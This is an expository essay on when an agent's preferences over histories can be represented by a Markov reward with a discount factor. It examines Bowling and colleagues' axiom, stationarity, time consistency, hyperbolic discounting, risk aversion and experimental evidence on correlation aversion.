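The theorem guarantees that r and γ exist, and the algorithm by Bowling and colleagues is meant to find them from an agent's choices. It lists the empty history ε, every single step t and every double step t·t, and sorts them by preference. For each history, it then searches for the weight p that makes the agent indifferent between that history and a lottery that gives the worst history on the list with probability p and the best with probability 1 − p. Continuity guarantees that this weight exists. The utility of a history is the weight for ε minus the weight for that history, so u(ε) = 0 and better histories have higher utilities.

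In the robot example, the rewards are 0 for a wait, 1 for a coffee and −2 for a spill, all undiscounted. The best history on the robot's list is ff and the worst is ss. The break-even weights are 1/3 for ε, 1/6 for f and 0 for ff, so u(f) = 1/3 − 1/6 = 1/6 and u(ff) = 1/3. The algorithm sets r(f) = u(f) = 1/6 and γ(f) = u(ff)/u(f) − 1 = 2 − 1 = 1, which is correct because the rewards are undiscounted. The reward is 1/6 instead of 1 only because the scale is arbitrary.

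Sorting takes most of the time, so the running time for n transitions grows as n log n. The search for the weights needs a correction because, as printed, it starts from a weight of 1 and multiplies by 3/2 or 1/2 at each step, which can produce a "probability" of 1.5. A binary search between 0 and 1 avoids this.

The formula for γ(t) also needs a repair, since it fails for a pure delay. Solving the recursion for γ(t) gives one that works more generally:

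γ(t) = [u(t·h) − u(t)]/u(h),

where h is any history whose utility is not zero. The published formula is the special case h = t. For the wait we can use h = f. Since u(w) = 0 and u(wf) = 1/6, the repaired formula gives γ(w) = (1/6 − 0)/(1/6) = 1.

Unless the agent is indifferent to everything, some single step can serve as h, because if every single step had a reward of zero, every longer history would also be worth zero. The algorithm can therefore choose one step k that the agent does not value the same as the empty history, and list t·k instead of t·t for each t. The list stays about the same length.

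The estimate is also more accurate when the reference step matters a lot to the agent. Suppose t has a reward of 0.01 and a discount factor of 1, and each utility the algorithm measures may be off by 0.001. The algorithm might then measure u(t) as 0.011 and u(t·t) as 0.019, and the published formula would give γ(t) ≈ 0.73. If it instead used a reference step k worth 1, errors of the same size could give γ(t) ≈ [1.009 − 0.011]/1.001 ≈ 0.997.

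In the framework of Bowling and colleagues, any history can follow any transition, so the repaired formula determines γ(t) for every t unless the agent is indifferent among all histories. An agent that prefers some histories to others therefore cannot satisfy the axiom with both γ = 1 and γ = 0.9. The theorem's description of γ as "the function for which Axiom 5 is satisfied" does not fit the indifferent agent, which satisfies the axiom with any γ.

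### Utilities with more than one number

Continuity rules out outcomes so bad that no chance of them is worth taking. Suppose an employer would give up any number of coffees to avoid any risk of the robot burning someone. They prefer two coffees to one, and one coffee to a burn. But no lottery between two coffees and a burn is exactly as good as one coffee, because the lottery is worse if there is any chance of a burn and better if there is none.

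Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that if expected utility theory drops the continuity axiom, utilities become lists of numbers in order of priority. The first number on which two lists differ determines which is better. This ranking is called lexicographic because dictionaries order words the same way.

Shakerinava and colleagues apply this to histories. They prove that completeness, transitivity, independence and temporal γ-indifference with one fixed γ hold if and only if

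u(t·h) = r(t) + γu(h),

where u and r are now lists of numbers and γ is still a single number between 0 and 1. The proof is the one given above, with B = ε, and it carries over because it never uses continuity except to get a utility made of one number.

With γ = 1, the agent adds up each entry of the reward vector separately. If a burn b has reward (−1, 0) and a coffee f has reward (0, 1), then a burn followed by two coffees has total reward (−1, 2). That is worse than any history without a burn, better than a burn followed by one coffee, and better than two burns followed by a hundred coffees.

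If memorylessness (allowing terminal steps) replaces temporal γ-indifference, the factor in front of u(h) can be a matrix. For a terminal step, the matrix is all zeros. Otherwise, it has positive numbers on its diagonal and zeros above it, so earlier entries of the utility vector may influence later ones, but not the reverse.

Shakerinava and colleagues need such an influence in the case they study most closely, which has a single unsafe outcome. Every history that contains a burn is then worth (−1, 0), no matter how many coffees come before or after it. For any safe step t that is not terminal,

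u(t·h) = (u₁(h), [1 + u₁(h)]r(t) + γ(t)u₂(h)),

where u₁ and u₂ are the two entries of u, and r(t) is an ordinary number. For a lottery, 1 + u₁ is the probability of staying safe. The reward r(t) therefore counts only if what follows is safe, and a coffee before a burn is worth nothing.

This employer's preferences violate the γ = 1 axiom. Suppose a fair coin decides whether a burn or nothing happens, and the robot must fetch a coffee before one of these two outcomes. The mixture is worth (−½, ½) if the coffee comes before nothing and (−½, 0) if it comes before the burn. The risk of a burn is the same in both cases, but the employer wants the coffee in the history where it counts. To get a constant discount factor in this model, Shakerinava and colleagues impose temporal γ-indifference only on the safe histories.

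### An axiom about total reward

*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland et al., 2025) adapts the axiom to agents that already have a reward but do not simply want to maximize it on average. Such an agent ranks probability distributions over its return, its total discounted reward. For example, it may want the return to be near a target or want to avoid very low returns.

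Their version is called fixed discount indifference. Temporal γ-indifference puts a step in front of each history, whereas this axiom multiplies every return by γ. It requires that doing so multiply every preference gap by one fixed number α. If f(c) is the utility of getting a return of c for certain, this means that for every c,

f(γc) = αf(c) + (1 − α)f(0).

Suppose γ = 0.9 and an agent's goal is to keep its return as close to zero as possible. Its utility function could be f(c) = −|c|, which satisfies the axiom with α = 0.9, or the negative squared distance, f(c) = −c², with α = 0.81. The discount on utility can therefore differ from the discount on reward.

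Ávila Pires and colleagues prove a counterpart of the Markov Reward Theorem for this axiom. Their agent keeps track of its stock C, a running total of past rewards. After each reward R the stock becomes C′ = (C + R)/γ, where dividing by γ keeps past and future rewards on the same scale. Preferences satisfy the four standard axioms and fixed discount indifference if and only if a new reward, which depends only on the stock and R, represents them with discount factor α. That new reward is

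αf(C′) − f(C) + (1 − α)f(0).

A designer can use it to turn the original objective into an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, provided that the new rewards have bounded expected size and, for discounted tasks that may never end, f has a bounded slope. Ávila Pires and colleagues also show that no choice of reward can do this for an objective that violates the axiom or is not an expected utility.

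The example of the employer who wants one coffee shows how much this axiom differs from the original. Let the return have two parts, the number of coffees x and the number of spills y, and let f(x, y) = min(x, 1) − 2y. With γ = 0.9, this goal violates fixed discount indifference. If there are no spills, scaling one coffee down to 0.9 reduces f from 1 to 0.9, which requires α = 0.9, but scaling two coffees down to 1.8 leaves f at 1, which requires α = 1.

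When γ = 1, the same goal satisfies the axiom, and so does every other f, because multiplying a return by 1 doesn't change it and α = 1 always works. The new reward is f(C + R) − f(C), which is 1 for the first coffee, 0 for the second and −2 for each spill. Temporal γ-indifference is still a restrictive condition at γ = 1, because adding a step to the front of a history changes the history even without discounting.

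## How is it related to stationary discounting and time consistency?

Economists had a condition close to temporal γ-indifference, called stationarity, long before reinforcement learning researchers did. They usually defend it by arguing that an agent without it will make plans and then abandon them. This argument does not support the γ = 1 axiom, because an agent that halves the value of whatever comes after each step keeps to its plans just as well as one that does not discount. Some agents that violate temporal γ-indifference altogether also keep to their plans just as well.

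### Koopmans's condition

Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, studied preferences over consumption programs that run forever. He showed that a handful of simple postulates already make a person impatient, at least for broad classes of programs. That result concerns endless programs, but one of his postulates matters for finite histories too. Write c·x for the program that starts with consumption c and continues with x. Stationarity requires that

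x ≿ y exactly when c·x ≿ c·y.

In an example from HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization*, a planner who prefers one apple today to two apples tomorrow must also prefer one apple in 30 days to two in 31. The first 30 days are the same in both options, so they can't change the ranking.

This is the memorylessness condition from the previous section, except that Koopmans's programs are infinite and involve no uncertainty. Epstein (1983) later extended the postulates to lotteries, using von Neumann–Morgenstern utility.

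The extension matters because a manager can be stationary about histories that are certain but not about lotteries. Suppose every coffee adds 1 to the value of a history, but a wait at the front replaces the value of what follows with its square root. Four coffees and nine coffees are then worth 4 and 9 without the wait, and 2 and 3 with it. As long as there are no spills, the wait doesn't change the ranking of histories that are certain. But it can reverse the ranking of lotteries. Without the wait, four coffees for certain are worth 4 and an even chance of nine coffees or none is worth 4.5, while with the wait they are worth 2 and 1.5.

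As the previous section showed, an agent that maximizes expected utility and is stationary about lotteries can apply any positive factor γ(t) to what follows a step. Temporal γ-indifference makes the utility gap between t·A and t·B equal to γ(t) times the gap between A and B. If γ(t) is positive, the two gaps have the same sign, so the axiom implies stationarity. Stationarity only requires the gap to keep its sign, so a manager with γ = 0.9 and one with γ = 0.01 are both stationary. The γ = 1 axiom also requires the gap to keep its size.

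Schwarz's *Time consistency and stationarity* discusses Koopmans's condition alongside a narrower version of stationarity that economists also use, due to Peter Fishburn and Ariel Rubinstein. The narrower version compares single rewards on particular dates. If you prefer X in n days to Y in m days, you must still prefer X when both are delayed by another k days. Koopmans's condition implies this if nothing happens on the other days, because the delay then just adds k empty days at the start.

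The reverse doesn't hold. The employer who wants only one coffee satisfies the narrower version, since a single coffee is worth 1 on any date. But this employer prefers f to w and is indifferent between ff and fw, which violates Koopmans's condition.

### A ranking that reverses

Many people would take $100 now over $120 in a week, but would rather have $120 in a year and a week than $100 in a year. Callender, in *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting* (2021), cites this as a common pattern in experiments going back to 1981. A constant discount factor can't produce it, so researchers often model it with hyperbolic discounting, in which the weight on future rewards falls quickly at first and then more slowly.

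A simple hyperbolic agent gives a reward that is k steps away the weight 1/(1 + k). It prefers a reward of 5 now to a reward of 9 one step later, because the 9 is worth only 9/2 = 4.5. If both rewards are delayed by one more step, they are worth 5/2 = 2.5 and 9/3 = 3, so it prefers the 9.

Let A be the history with the 5 right away, B the history with the 9 one step later, and w a wait. The gap between A and B is 0.5, and the gap between w·A and w·B is −0.5. Temporal γ-indifference would require −0.5 = γ(w) × 0.5, which holds only if γ(w) is −1, so no non-negative factor satisfies the axiom.

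The break-even test described earlier also fails for this agent. If the wait has probability p, putting it before A is worth 2.5p + 4.5(1 − p), and putting it before B is worth 3p + 5(1 − p). The second is always larger by 0.5, so no value of p makes the agent indifferent.

An agent with γ = 0.5 makes the same first choice, since it also values the two rewards at 5 and 4.5. After another step of delay it values them at 2.5 and 2.25, and still prefers the 5. Heavy discounting therefore doesn't explain why the hyperbolic agent changes its preference. Bowling and colleagues write that they do not specifically address hyperbolic discounting, but their theorem implies that no Markov reward on waits and payments, with discount factors between 0 and 1, can represent the hyperbolic agent's preferences.

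### Changing one's mind takes two dates

So far the hyperbolic agent has expressed two preferences at a single moment, about two different pairs of options, so it has not changed its mind. Whether it later abandons a plan depends on its preferences at that time, which the weights alone don't determine.

Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, therefore gives the agent a separate ranking for each date. Write (x, i) ∼ₛ (y, j) if on date s the agent is indifferent between getting x on date i and getting y on date j. For all rewards x and y, all dates that are not yet past, and every shift k:

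- Stationarity: (x, i) ∼ₛ (y, j) exactly when (x, i + k) ∼ₛ (y, j + k).
- Time invariance: (x, i) ∼ₛ (y, j) exactly when (x, i + k) ∼ₛ₊ₖ (y, j + k).
- Time consistency: (x, i) ∼ₛ (y, j) exactly when (x, i) ∼ₛ₊ₖ (y, j).

Stationarity compares rankings made on the same date when the rewards are shifted in time, while time consistency compares rankings of the same rewards, at fixed dates, made on different dates. Time invariance compares rankings when the rewards and the date of the ranking shift together, so the agent measures time from the date on which it makes each ranking.

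Halevy proves that any two of stationarity, time invariance and time consistency imply the third. Suppose that the agent is time invariant and time consistent, and that (x, i) ∼ₛ (y, j). By invariance, (x, i + k) ∼ₛ₊ₖ (y, j + k). By consistency, the agent is also indifferent between these two on date s, so (x, i + k) ∼ₛ (y, j + k). Each step also works in reverse, so the agent's preferences are stationary. The proofs of the other two cases are similar.

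The table applies this to the rewards of 5 and 9. Each cell gives the value of the 5, then the value of the 9.

| Agent | On date 0: 5 on date 0, 9 on date 1 | On date 0: 5 on date 1, 9 on date 2 | On date 1: 5 on date 1, 9 on date 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 | 5, 9 | 5, 9 | 5, 9 |
| γ = 0.9 | 5, 8.1 | 4.5, 7.29 | 5, 8.1 |
| γ = 0.5 | 5, 4.5 | 2.5, 2.25 | 5, 4.5 |
| Hyperbolic, weights restart each date | 5, 4.5 | 2.5, 3 | 5, 4.5 |
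| Hyperbolic, weights tied to the calendar | 5, 4.5 | 2.5, 3 | 2.5, 3 |
| γ = 0.5 on date 0, γ = 0.9 from date 1 | 5, 4.5 | 2.5, 2.25 | 5, 8.1 |

Stationarity requires the ranking to be the same in the first two columns of values, invariance requires it to be the same in the first and last, and time consistency requires it to be the same in the last two. The three agents with a constant discount factor meet all three requirements whatever the factor is, so time consistency gives no reason to choose γ = 1 over γ = 0.9.

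The two hyperbolic agents have the same preferences on date 0. On date 1, the agent that restarts its weights takes the 5 it had planned to pass up, while the agent with calendar weights follows its plan. The second agent is time consistent even though it is not stationary, so time consistency does not require temporal γ-indifference.

The agent in the last row is stationary on each date but still changes its mind, because its discount factor has changed. People like this seem to be common. Halevy asked first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia to choose between $100 and an amount between $99 and $110 a week later, with a parallel set of choices around $10. They made these choices both with the earlier payment due immediately and with it due in four weeks. Four weeks later, they chose again.

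More than half of the students were time consistent, but only three-quarters of those had stationary preferences. About half of the inconsistent students did too. Halevy suggests that some of them may have needed cash at one date and not at the other. A later study in rural Nigeria, which Callender describes, found that 43.4% of people violated consistency and that only about half of those also violated stationarity. Researchers can't identify who will change their mind by asking people to choose on just one date.

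### Stopwatches and calendars

Sixty years earlier, in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1955) asked when a person who keeps reconsidering a plan will carry it out. He separated two reasons for giving a future pleasure more or less weight. A person might value a glass of champagne next September 26 less because that date is a long way off, or more because it is his birthday. Only the weight that comes from distance changes as the date approaches.

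Suppose that only distance matters, and let λ(k) be the weight on a reward k steps away, with λ(0) = 1. Seen from date 0, a unit of reward on date k + 1 is worth λ(k + 1)/λ(k) units on date k. When date k arrives, the same unit is worth λ(1). If the person is to stick to any plan that trades one date against the other, these two rates must be equal for every k, and so

λ(k) = λ(1)ᵏ.

Strotz proves this in continuous time and calls exponential discounting, with discount factor λ(1), the harmony case. The proof does not determine the value of λ(1), and 1 is one of many permissible values.

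Strotz was also less critical of the other cases than many later economists were. He saw nothing plainly irrational in a person whose plans conflict with their later wishes, as long as the person takes the conflict into account. One way to do this is to remove the later choice. On date 0, the hyperbolic agent that restarts its weights values the reward of 9 on date 2 at 3 and the reward of 5 on date 1 at 2.5. If it foresees that it will take the 5, it should be willing to give up as much as 0.5 in reward now to lock in the 9. It could also plan around the choice it expects to make.

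An agent that doesn't foresee the conflict can be exploited. Suppose it holds a claim to the 5 on date 1. On date 0 it pays 0.4 to exchange this for the 9 on date 2, which it values more by 0.5. On date 1 it pays another 0.4 to switch back, because the 5 is now worth 5 to it and the 9 only 4.5. It ends up with its original claim, having paid 0.8. This is the exploitation economists usually have in mind when they call non-exponential discounting irrational. But an agent with calendar weights never switches back, so it can't be exploited this way.

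Governments that use declining discount rates face a version of this choice. Various European public institutions use such rates, while US ones use constant rates, according to a discussion paper by the economist Webb. A government that discounts the next few decades at a higher rate than later ones can either restart the schedule at every review, which may lead it to abandon its own long-term projects, or tie the schedule to calendar dates.

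The axiom restricts an agent's attitude to delay only if the same transition can occur earlier or later. If the agent's observations include the date, a reward of 5 on date 1 and a reward of 5 on date 2 are different transitions. The designer can then build the calendar weights into the rewards, making them 5/2 and 5/3, and add them up without discounting. The agent satisfies the γ = 1 axiom but still strongly prefers early dates. Putting a wait in front of a history doesn't postpone anything in it, because each transition keeps its original date.

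### Consistency in reinforcement learning

Bowling and colleagues have a consistency condition of their own, which they discuss in an appendix. Take a lottery C that might or might not begin with the steps in some history h. Let C[h→A] be the lottery that is like C except that, if h happens, what follows comes from A. Sequential consistency requires that

h·A ≻ h·B exactly when C[h→A] ≻ C[h→B],

where ≻ means strict preference. In other words, what the agent wants to happen after h should be the same whether h is certain or only possible.

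This follows from independence. If C begins with h with probability q, then C[h→A] is a mixture of h·A with probability q and the rest of C with probability 1 − q. C[h→B] is the same mixture with h·B in place of h·A, so the agent's preference between the two mixtures depends only on its preference between h·A and h·B. The condition needs q to be positive, which the printed axiom omits. If q is zero, both lotteries are just C, and the agent is indifferent between them even if it prefers h·A to h·B.

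Bowling and colleagues think sequential consistency is much harder to reject than independence. Sequential consistency is also much weaker than temporal γ-indifference. Every agent that satisfies the four standard axioms is sequentially consistent, including the employer who wants one coffee and a hyperbolic agent that always ranks whole histories from their first step.

Bowling and colleagues represent the passage of time by keeping each past step in the history as a certainty. After a wait w, the hyperbolic agent therefore compares w·A, worth 2.5, with w·B, worth 3, and sticks to its plan to choose B. If it forgot the wait, it would compare A, worth 5, with B, worth 4.5, and switch to A.

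Stationarity guarantees that these two comparisons agree, and so does temporal γ-indifference for any positive γ. When γ(t) = 0, the comparisons still don't conflict, because an agent that remembers t is indifferent to everything that follows and has no reason to reject what its counterpart that forgets t would choose.

Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, uses a stronger framework, in which consistency does produce a discount factor. The agent ranks prospects, each of which consists of a starting state and a policy to follow from there. Suppose it is in state s and about to take action a. Dynamic consistency requires it to rank the policies it could follow afterward in the same way before it acts and just after, when it does not yet know which state comes next. Together with expected utility, this gives

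U(s, a, Π) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) E[U(s′, Π)],

where Π is the later policy, s′ is the next state, E is the expected value and Γ(s, a) is a positive number. The proof uses the uniqueness of von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, like the derivation of the memoryless form.

Sequential consistency gives no such equation because it lets the agent's preferences depend on everything that has happened. Pitis assumes that preferences over prospects don't depend on the time or on the earlier history. This assumption takes the place of time invariance, so Pitis derives a discount factor in the same way that Halevy derives stationarity. If some of the past matters to the agent, Pitis proposes including it in the state.

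Dynamic consistency doesn't limit how large Γ(s, a) can be or require it to be the same for every action. Pitis imagines an agent that walks along a cliff forever and can jump down to a lower path but not climb back up. Staying on the low path is worth 100, the middle path 0 and the high path 50. With reasonable-looking values for the routes that include a jump, no constant γ below 1 fits all the values. At γ = 0.9, rewards that match the values of the best routes would make staying on the high path worth −30 and staying on the middle path worth −20, which reverses their order.

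Meyer and Epstein excluded factors above 1 by assuming that the utility of every possible stream stays within some bound. If a step has no reward and a factor of 2, each time it is added to the front of a history, the history's utility doubles, eventually exceeding any bound. Pitis replies that the agent may be unable to keep repeating the step, just as no chess game consists of the same pawn move over and over, and so needs no opinion about such a stream. Pitis does require discounting in the long run, but through a separate axiom about endless processes. The two sides disagree about factors above 1, but both allow 0.9 as well as 1 for a pure delay.

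### Does temporal neutrality imply exponential discounting?

A case for exponential discounting has to defend both invariance and consistency, because invariance alone allows hyperbolic discounting and consistency alone allows weights that depend on the calendar date. Callender (2023), in *Temporal Neutrality Implies Exponential Temporal Discounting*, tries to derive both from time neutrality, the view that the timing of a good or bad thing does not in itself affect its value.

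Callender distinguishes between whether an event is past, present or future, which changes as time passes, and its calendar date, which doesn't. If it makes no difference whether an event is present or future, then a person's ranking of two dated rewards should be time consistent, meaning that it doesn't change just because the present has moved. If the calendar date makes no difference, the ranking should also be time invariant, meaning that it doesn't change when both rewards and the moment of choice move by the same amount. By Halevy's result, time consistency and time invariance together imply stationarity, which implies exponential discounting under the standard background axioms.

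The derivation works, but the neutrality it needs is much weaker than what people usually mean by the word. An agent with γ = 0.9 satisfies both conditions, yet it prefers 9.5 today to 10 tomorrow only because today is earlier. Most people who call themselves neutral about time would object to that. Full neutrality about the calendar would rule out any preference for earlier rewards as such, so exponential discounting would follow only in the degenerate case where γ = 1.

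Callender agrees that his argument permits a discount rate of zero without implying it. To get zero, he suggests a stricter condition, that someone who is indifferent between x and y on one date should be indifferent between them on any other date. But as he writes it, x and y always arrive on the same date, so the agent's weight for that date multiplies both and cancels. The agent with γ = 0.9 therefore meets the condition too. To exclude discounting, the condition would have to require indifference between x on one date and the same x on another.

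Neutrality about dates is not quite the same as the γ = 1 axiom. The office manager who subtracts 1 for a wait and doesn't discount satisfies the axiom. This manager doesn't care about the order of a fixed set of steps, but does care about adding a step. The employer who wants one coffee is completely neutral about dates but violates the axiom.

Neutrality about order leads to γ = 1 if the agent adds up rewards with a constant discount factor. Then fw is worth r(f) + γr(w) and wf is worth r(w) + γr(f). If a coffee and a wait have different rewards, these values are equal only when γ = 1. So strict neutrality can determine the discount factor for an agent whose utility has the discounted form, but it can't show that utility should have that form.

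Callender questions both of his premises. Consistency seems too strong for people whose tastes change. He no longer prefers chocolate ice cream to coffee ice cream, and he sees no reason why the old preference should still count. Invariance seems even less plausible at first, since anniversaries, wars and financial crises all give people reasons to care about dates. He likes a reply by the philosopher Katie Steele, which is to treat such reasons as part of the value of the outcome and reserve the discount function for distance from the present. A designer does this by putting calendar weights into the rewards.

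Schwarz finds a problem that remains even if tastes and circumstances stay the same. Suppose you like an occasional glass of wine but not wine every day. You had none yesterday and will have none tomorrow, so you want a glass today. You also know you will have wine in nine days, so you would rather not have any in ten. When day ten comes, you will still prefer not to have any. Your preferences are time-consistent but not stationary, and they violate invariance because that condition doesn't account for what you drank the day before.

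Halevy says that his definitions don't require the value of a reward to be independent of what happens on other days. Schwarz argues that they do, because they compare a reward on one date with a reward on another without mentioning the days around them. Halevy's proof is correct for the rankings he defines, but Schwarz is right that those rankings leave out part of what someone who cares about patterns is choosing. If we rank whole histories instead, that part is included, and the wine drinker has a stable ranking that isn't stationary.

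Callender (2021) uses a similar case against stationarity. Someone planning three days of dinners may prefer fish, vegetables, fish to vegetables, fish, vegetables, but reverse that preference if they had fish the day before, because they never want fish twice in a row. They may enjoy the second fish just as much as the first and still want variety. He concludes that non-exponential discounting is often rational, and he points out that the exponential standard requires little. An agent with γ = 0.01 will accept a loss of 90 on the next step for a gain of 1 now, since 1 − 0.01 × 90 = 0.1 is positive, and it will keep to that plan every time.

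## Is the axiom about delay or about risk?

The γ = 1 axiom requires an agent to be both indifferent to pure delay and risk neutral about its total reward, which means caring only about the average total and not about how widely the possible totals are spread. An agent that doesn't mind waiting still violates the axiom if it is risk averse about its total reward.

### Delay indifference without risk neutrality

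Suppose the office manager ranks histories by their total undiscounted reward x when outcomes are certain, and that there are no spills, so x is never negative. The manager's utility could be x, √x, x² or any other increasing function f(x), since all of these give the same ranking when outcomes are certain. They differ only in how they rank lotteries.

A pure delay makes no difference, whichever function f the manager has. Putting a step t in front of a history changes its total from x to x + r(t), and its utility from f(x) to f(x + r(t)). If r(t) = 0, the utility is still f(x).

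For steps with a reward, the axiom is more demanding. If A and B are histories with totals x and y, it requires

f(x + r(t)) − f(x) = f(y + r(t)) − f(y).

Among increasing functions, only a straight line satisfies this for every step and every total.

If the extra step in the earlier coin flip between ten coffees and two is a coffee instead of a wait, a manager with f(x) = √x cares which history gets it. Adding the coffee before the ten gives an even chance of 11 or 2 coffees, and adding it before the two gives an even chance of 10 or 3. Both lotteries average 6.5 coffees, but the manager values them at 2.37 and 2.45, and so prefers to add the coffee to the worse history. If the extra step is a wait, the manager is indifferent, because either placement leaves an even chance of 10 or 2.

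This kind of risk neutrality concerns reward rather than money. The reward for a step can be any number, so a step that earns $100 may have less than twice the reward of a step that earns $50. Someone with those rewards would turn down a fair bet on a single payment and could still satisfy the axiom. The axiom excludes any further caution about the sum of the rewards.

### Risk aversion that looks like discounting

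Now let the manager's utility be u(h) = 1 − exp(−x), which rises ever more slowly as x grows. Allow spills again, with a reward of −2. Putting t in front of h gives

u(t·h) = 1 − exp(−r(t)) exp(−x).

Since exp(−x) = 1 − u(h), this is the same as

u(t·h) = [1 − exp(−r(t))] + exp(−r(t)) u(h).

The equation has the form of the recursion in the Markov Reward Theorem, with exp(−r(t)) in the place of the discount factor.

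| Step | r(t) | New reward, 1 − exp(−r(t)) | Factor, exp(−r(t)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Coffee | 1 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| Spill | −2 | −6.39 | 7.39 |

The factor for a wait is 1 because this manager is perfectly patient. The factor of 0.37 for a coffee measures risk aversion. Once the manager has one coffee, the difference between ten more and two more matters less, however soon they arrive. After a spill, that difference matters about seven times as much as it does after a coffee.

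The manager's preferences are memoryless, but they violate the official form of temporal γ-indifference because the factor for a spill is above 1. If no step had a negative reward, they would satisfy the official axiom too, and an observer could easily mistake the factors for impatience. With the milder utility 1 − exp(−0.1x), for instance, the factor for a coffee is about 0.9.

The break-even test can separate the two explanations if the extra step is a wait. For the manager in the table, the break-even weight is 0.73 when the extra step is a coffee and ½ when it is a wait. Impatience would push the weight above ½ in both cases.

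Impatience is harder to distinguish from risk-seeking when the wait itself counts as a loss. The earlier manager who valued three coffees at 8 and one coffee at 2, and halved both for a wait, could be impatient. But 8 and 2 are also 2³ and 2¹, and subtracting 1 from the exponent halves each value, so the same choices fit a risk-seeking manager who doesn't discount and counts each wait as losing one coffee. A wait with nothing after it still distinguishes the two, since only the risk-seeking manager minds it.

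Straight lines and exponentials are the only increasing functions of the total that fit the recursion. To see this, set f(0) = 0 and let c(x) be the factor that a total of x applies to whatever comes next, so that

f(x + y) = f(x) + c(x)f(y).

Swapping x and y doesn't change the left side, so f(x)[1 − c(y)] = f(y)[1 − c(x)]. Hence 1 − c(x) = k f(x) for some constant k. If k = 0, c(x) is always 1 and f is a straight line. Otherwise, substituting back gives c(x + y) = c(x)c(y), so c is an exponential and f(x) = [1 − c(x)]/k.

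The manager with f(x) = √x isn't even memoryless, because the number of coffees so far affects which option the manager prefers. With no coffees so far, the manager prefers four coffees for certain, worth 2, to an even chance of ten or none, worth 1.58. After nine coffees, the certain option is worth 3.61 and the gamble 3.68, so the manager prefers the gamble.

Computer scientists found the same limit by studying what an agent can compute. Dynamic programming finds a good policy by working backward from the last step. Ávila Pires and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Marthe and colleagues that, for undiscounted tasks of fixed length, this method can optimize only exponential utilities unless the agent keeps track of its past reward.

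### Spreading the good steps or bunching them

Consider two lotteries over histories of two steps:

½ fw + ½ wf and ½ ff + ½ ww.

In both lotteries, the robot has an even chance of fetching a coffee on the first step and an even chance on the second. In the first lottery, it always fetches exactly one coffee, so the total is 1. In the second, it fetches either two coffees or none, so the total is 2 or 0.

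Economists call an agent correlation averse if it prefers the first kind of lottery, in which good and bad outcomes offset each other. The manager with exponential utility is correlation averse, valuing the first lottery at 0.63 and the second at 0.43. The swap condition rules out this preference because it requires indifference between the two.

A constant discount factor doesn't produce correlation aversion. With γ = 0.9, both lotteries are worth ½(1 + 0.9) = 0.95, because they give the same chance of a coffee at each date. The two tests therefore detect different departures from the γ = 1 axiom.

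| How the manager values histories | Indifferent to a pure delay | Indifferent to correlation | γ = 1 axiom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Discounted total, γ = 0.9 | No | Yes | No |
| 1 − exp(−total) | Yes | No | No |
| 1 − exp(−discounted total), γ = 0.9 | No | No | No |

The swap condition concerns both delay and risk because the two beginnings it compares may differ in length. If they are equally long, a constant discount factor cancels out, and the condition concerns only the correlation between beginnings and endings. If one beginning is longer, swapping the endings also changes which ending comes later.

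If the factor varies from step to step, correlation can matter even for an agent that satisfies the general axiom. For two steps a and b, the advantage of the mixed lottery over the bunched one is

½[r(a) − r(b)][γ(b) − γ(a)].

The agent is correlation averse if the better step has the smaller factor, as a coffee does for the exponential manager.

### How people feel about correlation

Rohde and Yu (2022), in *Intertemporal Correlation Aversion*, measured this attitude in 256 students at Erasmus University Rotterdam. In the main lottery, each student would receive two payments, each equally likely to be €5 or €10. The second payment equaled the first in one version, was the other amount in another, and was independent of the first in a third. The payments came that day and 4 weeks later, after 1 and 5 weeks, or after 1 and 24 weeks.

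For each combination, the students chose between the lottery and amounts from €1 to €20 paid today. The amount at which a student switched was the lottery's present value to that student. Rohde and Yu paid out one randomly selected decision, and analyzed the answers of 251 students after dropping five who often switched inconsistently.

Ignoring delay, the offsetting payments always add up to €15, while the matching payments add up to €10 or €20. On average, the students valued the offsetting version more, by 5.6%, 6.9% and 8.0% of the value of the independent version for the three pairs of dates. Describing the lotteries so as to draw attention to the correlation, or away from it, didn't significantly change these differences.

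Individual students varied a lot around these averages. Between 34% and 38% were indifferent to correlation and 12–17% preferred it, depending on how Rohde and Yu classified them. The share who were indifferent may be somewhat overstated, because a student whose values differed by only a few cents would usually switch at the same row.

The independent version is an even mixture of the offsetting and matching versions, so under expected utility its utility must lie exactly halfway between theirs. Someone who prefers offsetting payments to independent ones must then also prefer independent payments to matching ones. For each pair of dates, 58–68% of the students had different attitudes in the two comparisons. If their choices are taken at face value, most of them violated the independence axiom as well as the γ = 1 axiom.

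Measurement error could account for part of this. A student who accidentally gives too high a value for the independent lottery will seem to dislike matching payments more and to like offsetting payments less. Such errors would make the two measures negatively correlated, and Rohde and Yu found correlations between −0.44 and −0.34. Comparing offsetting with matching payments avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on the value of the independent lottery.

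Rohde and Yu also describe two earlier experiments in which people chose directly between the two kinds of correlation and tended to prefer the offsetting kind. Lanier, Miao and colleagues found widespread violations of indifference and strong evidence of correlation aversion in *Intertemporal Consumption with Risk* (2022). Many people therefore violate the γ = 1 axiom for a reason unrelated to impatience.

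### Wanting the better prize sooner

In *Time lotteries and stochastic impatience*, DeJarnette, Dillenberger and colleagues (2020) studied a preference close to the axiom's comparison. Suppose a fair coin determines whether someone gets a large prize or a small one, and one of the prizes has to come later. The person is stochastically impatient if they want the large prize to be the one that comes sooner.

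If D(t) is the discount on date t and v is the value of a prize, the advantage of giving the earlier date t₀ to the large prize x, and the later date t₁ to the small prize y, is

½[D(t₀) − D(t₁)][v(x) − v(y)].

This is positive whenever D falls over time and zero when D is constant, in which case the person is indifferent. The γ = 1 axiom, applied to a pure delay, requires this indifference, so the axiom is the boundary case of stochastic impatience. Agents that discount are on one side of the boundary, and agents that would rather delay the better prize are on the other.

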